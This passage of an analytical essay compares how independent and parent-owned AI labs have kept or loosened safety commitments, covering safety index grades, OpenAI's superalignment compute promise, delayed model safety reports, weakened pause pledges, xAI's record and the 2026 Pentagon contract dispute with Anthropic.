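| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | 20% |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | 21% |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F | D | 16% |
| Microsoft | Not graded | | | | 18% |

The independent labs come first on both lists, but their lead is smaller in the two domains where the index grades conduct most directly. "Risk assessment" covers the tests that companies ran, and "current harms" covers safety incidents and how well models perform on safety benchmarks. Google DeepMind matched OpenAI in both. OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind comes from its safety framework, its governance, and its plans and research on extreme risks.

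One of the governance indicators is the company's legal structure, so a lab earns credit for the feature whose effect is in question. Excluding the governance domain changes little, with the published letter grades then averaging about 2.5 for Anthropic, 2.1 for OpenAI and 2.0 for Google DeepMind. The differences among in-house labs are much larger. For example, xAI's overall score is about a third of Google DeepMind's.

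Independence doesn't guarantee a good framework either. Stelling and colleagues gave their lowest score, 8%, to Cohere, a start-up with no parent company, and gave another start-up, Magic, 11%. Microsoft, which the index leaves out, made the strongest commitment to internal audit of the twelve companies. That fits the argument that a large company already employs people who can check its work.

Stelling and colleagues scored what each framework promised, so a company could score well by promising an outside audit and then hiring a weak auditor. Meta's framework scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind's, but AI Lab Watch, which also considers matters such as safety research, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%. Anthropic's high score is also out of date, because it is based on a May 2025 version of its policy that the company has since replaced.

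The index also relies on what companies disclose, and the Future of Life Institute could not check their claims independently, so a secretive lab may behave better or worse than its grade implies. When reviewers could compare a company's policy with its record, they often found that the two differed. They judged that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had treated internal critics worse than their whistleblowing policies would suggest, and singled out Meta for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising it.

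At a summit in Seoul in 2024, all six labs promised to publish a safety framework, and all six have done so. Six other signatories had not when Stelling and colleagues wrote, including Inflection AI, Mustafa Suleyman's former company. But publishing a document takes little effort, so promises that require a lab to give up computing power, time or customers are a better test of its commitment to safety.

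### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused the team's requests for processors and that the team never got close to the promised share.

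Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said the company was committed to doing it. OpenAI did not publish figures that would have let outsiders check how much the team had received. It made the promise to support a team that lasted less than a year, though it could argue that the four years run until July 2027 and that other staff now do similar research.

The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. If the company had 100 units then and 2,000 by 2027, the promised share would be 20 units, or 1% of the 2027 total.

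Nonprofit control did not protect the team's budget. No in-house lab is known to have promised its safety researchers a fixed share of computing power, so nobody can say whether a parent company would have kept such a promise. People who favour a rich parent would argue that a lab short of computing power will always put its next product first.

### Safety reports that arrive after the model

Google and OpenAI were among the companies that promised the White House in July 2023 to publish a report on every significant new model they released. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, without one. It published a short report about three weeks later. Google said the first release was experimental and that it had planned to publish the report when the model became generally available.

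In August 2025, sixty British lawmakers signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its safety commitments. Google DeepMind answered that it was honouring them and that outside testers had examined the model. Members of the public were using the "experimental" model from the first day, which weakens that defence in one respect. But the promise to the White House set no deadline, so Google could publish late without clearly breaking it.

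Labs without a parent company did much the same. OpenAI, which is controlled by a charity, released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. That July, xAI, a private company controlled by Elon Musk, released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual summary of a model's test results, although its framework had committed it to sharing such results. A subsidiary of Alphabet also released a model before publishing its safety test results, and all three releases came within four months.

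The order of testing and use also matters inside a lab. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing of its model "was only completed after some period of broad internal use." No other company in the index has disclosed how its outside tests relate to internal use, so OpenAI's openness exposes it to criticism that a more secretive lab would avoid.

### Promises to stop

Anthropic used to have the clearest commitment to stop. Its 2023 scaling policy said it would pause if a model became too dangerous for the safeguards in place. Version 3, released in February 2026, removed the promise to do this alone. Anthropic now commits only to consider a pause, depending on what its competitors are doing. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. The revised policy provides for more outside review of the company's risk reports than before, but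 it gives less assurance that Anthropic will act on a bad result.

Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic with explaining at length why it loosened its safety framework. Google DeepMind and xAI gave no clear justification when they loosened theirs. Anthropic's explanation did not satisfy the index's reviewers, one of whom thought the company's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board."

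Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy already allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the overall risk. Other labs now have similar provisions. OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its requirements in response to competitors' behaviour. Meta's applies its strictest threshold only to a model that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, which excludes a model that matches a rival's.

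Google DeepMind made several such changes between versions 2.0 and 3.0 of its framework. It can now justify a release on the grounds that the model adds little to the risk that competitors' models already pose. Version 2.0 gave a doubling in the speed of AI research as an example of a danger sign, but version 3.0 mentions only a substantial acceleration. Version 2.0 also named three internal councils with a role in safety decisions, while version 3.0 refers to an "appropriate governance function." Outsiders would find it harder to tell whether the lab had broken the new promises.

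Labs have a reasonable defence of these clauses. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out that a lab with fixed limits may fall behind competitors with weaker ones. But relative limits can loosen a lot through small steps. If two labs take turns accepting 10% more risk than the other, the accepted risk will more than double after eight turns.

The index's reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), this suggests that the labs' voluntary safety system is eroding before governments have built a durable replacement. Because two of these labs are in-house and two are independent, ownership cannot easily explain the retreat. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis also moved in the opposite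 direction, saying they could support a pause in frontier development, but only if their competitors stopped too.

Anthropic held back a model even after dropping its pledge. In April 2026 it described Mythos, which could find unknown flaws in almost every major operating system and browser and write programs to exploit them, in some cases for less than $50 a run. The public had to wait until June for Fable 5, a successor with safeguards. Anthropic accepted this delay while competing with rivals for customers, although the National Security Agency was using a version of Mythos by April. Within days of Fable 5's release, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, citing national security.

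Google has not publicly faced a comparable choice. By the summer of 2026 its models were less capable than its rivals', so it had fewer occasions to withhold a model for being too capable.

### xAI before and after SpaceX

xAI is now an in-house lab, but it built much of its record while it was a separate company. Its draft framework of February 2025 promised that outsiders would test its safeguards and that it would notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases. In the final version, released that August, xAI dropped the promise of outside testing and said only that it "may" notify the authorities. It also removed specific limits on dangerous abilities. Grok 4, which it had released the month before, exceeded the draft's limits in tests of its ability to carry out cyberattacks.

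A more serious incident followed in January 2026, when researchers cited by the institute found that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in less than two weeks, around 23,000 of which depicted children. xAI first blamed its users, then said it had stopped the Grok account on X, Musk's social network, from sexualising pictures of real people. Journalists found that the separate Grok app still did so.

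SpaceX took over xAI the next month. The lab is now called SpaceXAI, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*. When the institute's reviewers examined the lab's framework in June, it was still the August 2025 version. For the first time, the lab also did not return the institute's questionnaire. It fell from fourth place to seventh in the index, and the institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

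xAI therefore did not visibly improve in its first four months under a larger parent. The poor grade is hard to blame on the merger, though, because the worst incidents came before it. Musk controlled xAI before and after the merger, so the change of legal form did not put anyone new in charge.

### The Pentagon's demand

Military contracts allow the closest comparison between labs, because the same customer made the same demand of several of them. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. By early 2026 it wanted to use AI models for any lawful purpose, including on classified networks.

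The labs had made different promises beforehand. Google pledged in 2018 not to build AI for weapons. That year it withdrew from bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, saying the work might conflict with its principles. Google deleted the pledge in February 2025. Hassabis, who had made a ban on military use a condition of selling DeepMind in 2014, co-wrote the explanation, which cited a complex geopolitical landscape and argued that democracies should lead in AI.

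OpenAI removed its ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024, while its charity still had full control. It kept a separate rule against using its tools to develop weapons. OpenAI has since said that the armed forces need powerful AI because potential adversaries are adopting it. In November 2024, Meta exempted American agencies and their allies from its own military ban. xAI has sought defence work from the start and presents it as a patriotic duty.

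Anthropic began supplying intelligence and defence agencies through the software company Palantir in late 2024, and later built models for them that were less likely to refuse work involving classified material. But it insisted that its models not be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. It argued that the law on surveillance had not caught up with AI, and that current models were too unreliable to operate weapons without human control.

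Dario Amodei publicly rejected the Pentagon's terms on 26 February 2026. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Challenge Any Supply Chain Risk Designation* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026) reports that the Pentagon formally designated the company a supply-chain risk in early March, under a power it normally reserves for foreign adversaries. The Pentagon gave military commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from their systems.

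OpenAI announced an agreement for classified networks two days after Amodei's refusal. After critics complained that it left room for mass surveillance, OpenAI added a clause stating that its system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons." It argues that this wording, existing law and its technical safeguards will also keep its models out of autonomous weapons. OpenAI therefore claims to protect much the same limits as Anthropic by other means. But "intentionally" is open to interpretation, and outsiders cannot see how either party to the agreement applies it on a classified network.

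Google signed in April without publicly seeking firm guarantees, although it says AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight." xAI, Microsoft and Amazon made similar deals, and Nolan describes Anthropic as the only outlier.

Anthropic has had mixed results in court. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, ruled that the Pentagon had violated the company's constitutional rights, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The Pentagon had issued a second designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk under a different law, and a senior official quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* said the company was still blacklisted. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold that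 second designation. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the ruling supports restrictions on both defence contractors and the armed forces, and that Anthropic was considering a further appeal.

Losing the contract probably did not hurt Anthropic much. The contract was worth at most $200 million, and Anthropic says it had already given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. The designation could cost much more if defence contractors avoid its models altogether, and Amodei could not have known in February how far the government would go. Anthropic also had a product the government wanted. Judge Lin noted that the Pentagon kept pursuing work with the company after calling it a risk. A lab with a weaker model might have lost more by refusing.

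A lab can keep a safety commitment and still be involved in a disaster if the commitment is too narrow to prevent one. Keeping its two limits did not keep Anthropic's technology out of lethal operations. The Washington Post, as cited by the institute, reported that Claude may have helped select targets before American strikes hit a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February and killed at least 175 people, most of them young girls. Anthropic has neither confirmed nor denied this. Amodei said he did not know how the military had used the system, but that the use would not have crossed the company's limits because a person made the final decision.

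### What ownership can explain

Of the six companies Nolan names, every one with an in-house lab signed, and the only refusal came from an independent lab. This is weak evidence for separation. Two of the six, OpenAI and Anthropic, are independent, so if exactly one company refused and ownership made no difference, there would still be a one-in-three chance that it would be an independent lab.

Changes over time are harder to explain by ownership. Google owned DeepMind both in 2018, when Google gave up military work, and in 2026, when it signed a military deal. In 2018 thousands of employees protested, at least a dozen resigned, and the disputed drone contract was worth less than $10 million. By 2026 Google's rivals were signing similar deals, and staff protests did not change Google's decision.

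Still, separation seems to have made Anthropic's refusal possible. Amazon and Google, two of its largest investors, both accepted the Pentagon's terms for their own technology. Either company could have overruled Amodei if it had owned Anthropic outright, but as minority investors they could not. Altman was similarly free of a parent company and made a different choice.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust deserves less credit for Anthropic's decision to keep the limits than it might seem to. In February 2026, the directors it had chosen were not yet a majority of Anthropic's board. Amodei and his fellow executives apparently kept the limits because they wanted to, not because the trustees forced them to.

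Anthropic removed its promise to pause in the same month that it refused the Pentagon, under the same executives and charter. A likely reason is that Anthropic could have lost its place among the leading labs by pausing alone, while refusing the Pentagon risked the business of one customer and its contractors. If that is right, a charter may help a lab accept a moderate loss to keep a promise, but it won't make the lab accept one that threatens its survival.

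Founders also complicate the comparison because they choose their labs' structures. Anthropic's founders gave their company a trust, but they might have refused the Pentagon's terms even without one. Musk chose a different kind of company and promised fewer limits. Differences between the two labs could therefore come from their leaders as much as their charters, and six labs are too few to separate these influences statistically.

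Counting broken promises would not help either. If one lab keeps seven of ten demanding promises and another keeps both of its two easy ones, the second has a perfect record but five fewer safeguards. xAI broke no pledge when it sold Grok to the Pentagon, because it had never promised to limit military use. Anthropic and OpenAI also publish more about how they work than xAI does, so outsiders have more chances to catch them breaking promises.

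A lab that changed leaders but kept its charter would be more informative. Anthropic doesn't yet offer this evidence, because its founders are still in charge. If their successors personally disliked an expensive limit but kept it because the trust's directors insisted, that would show that the structure had preserved the commitment.
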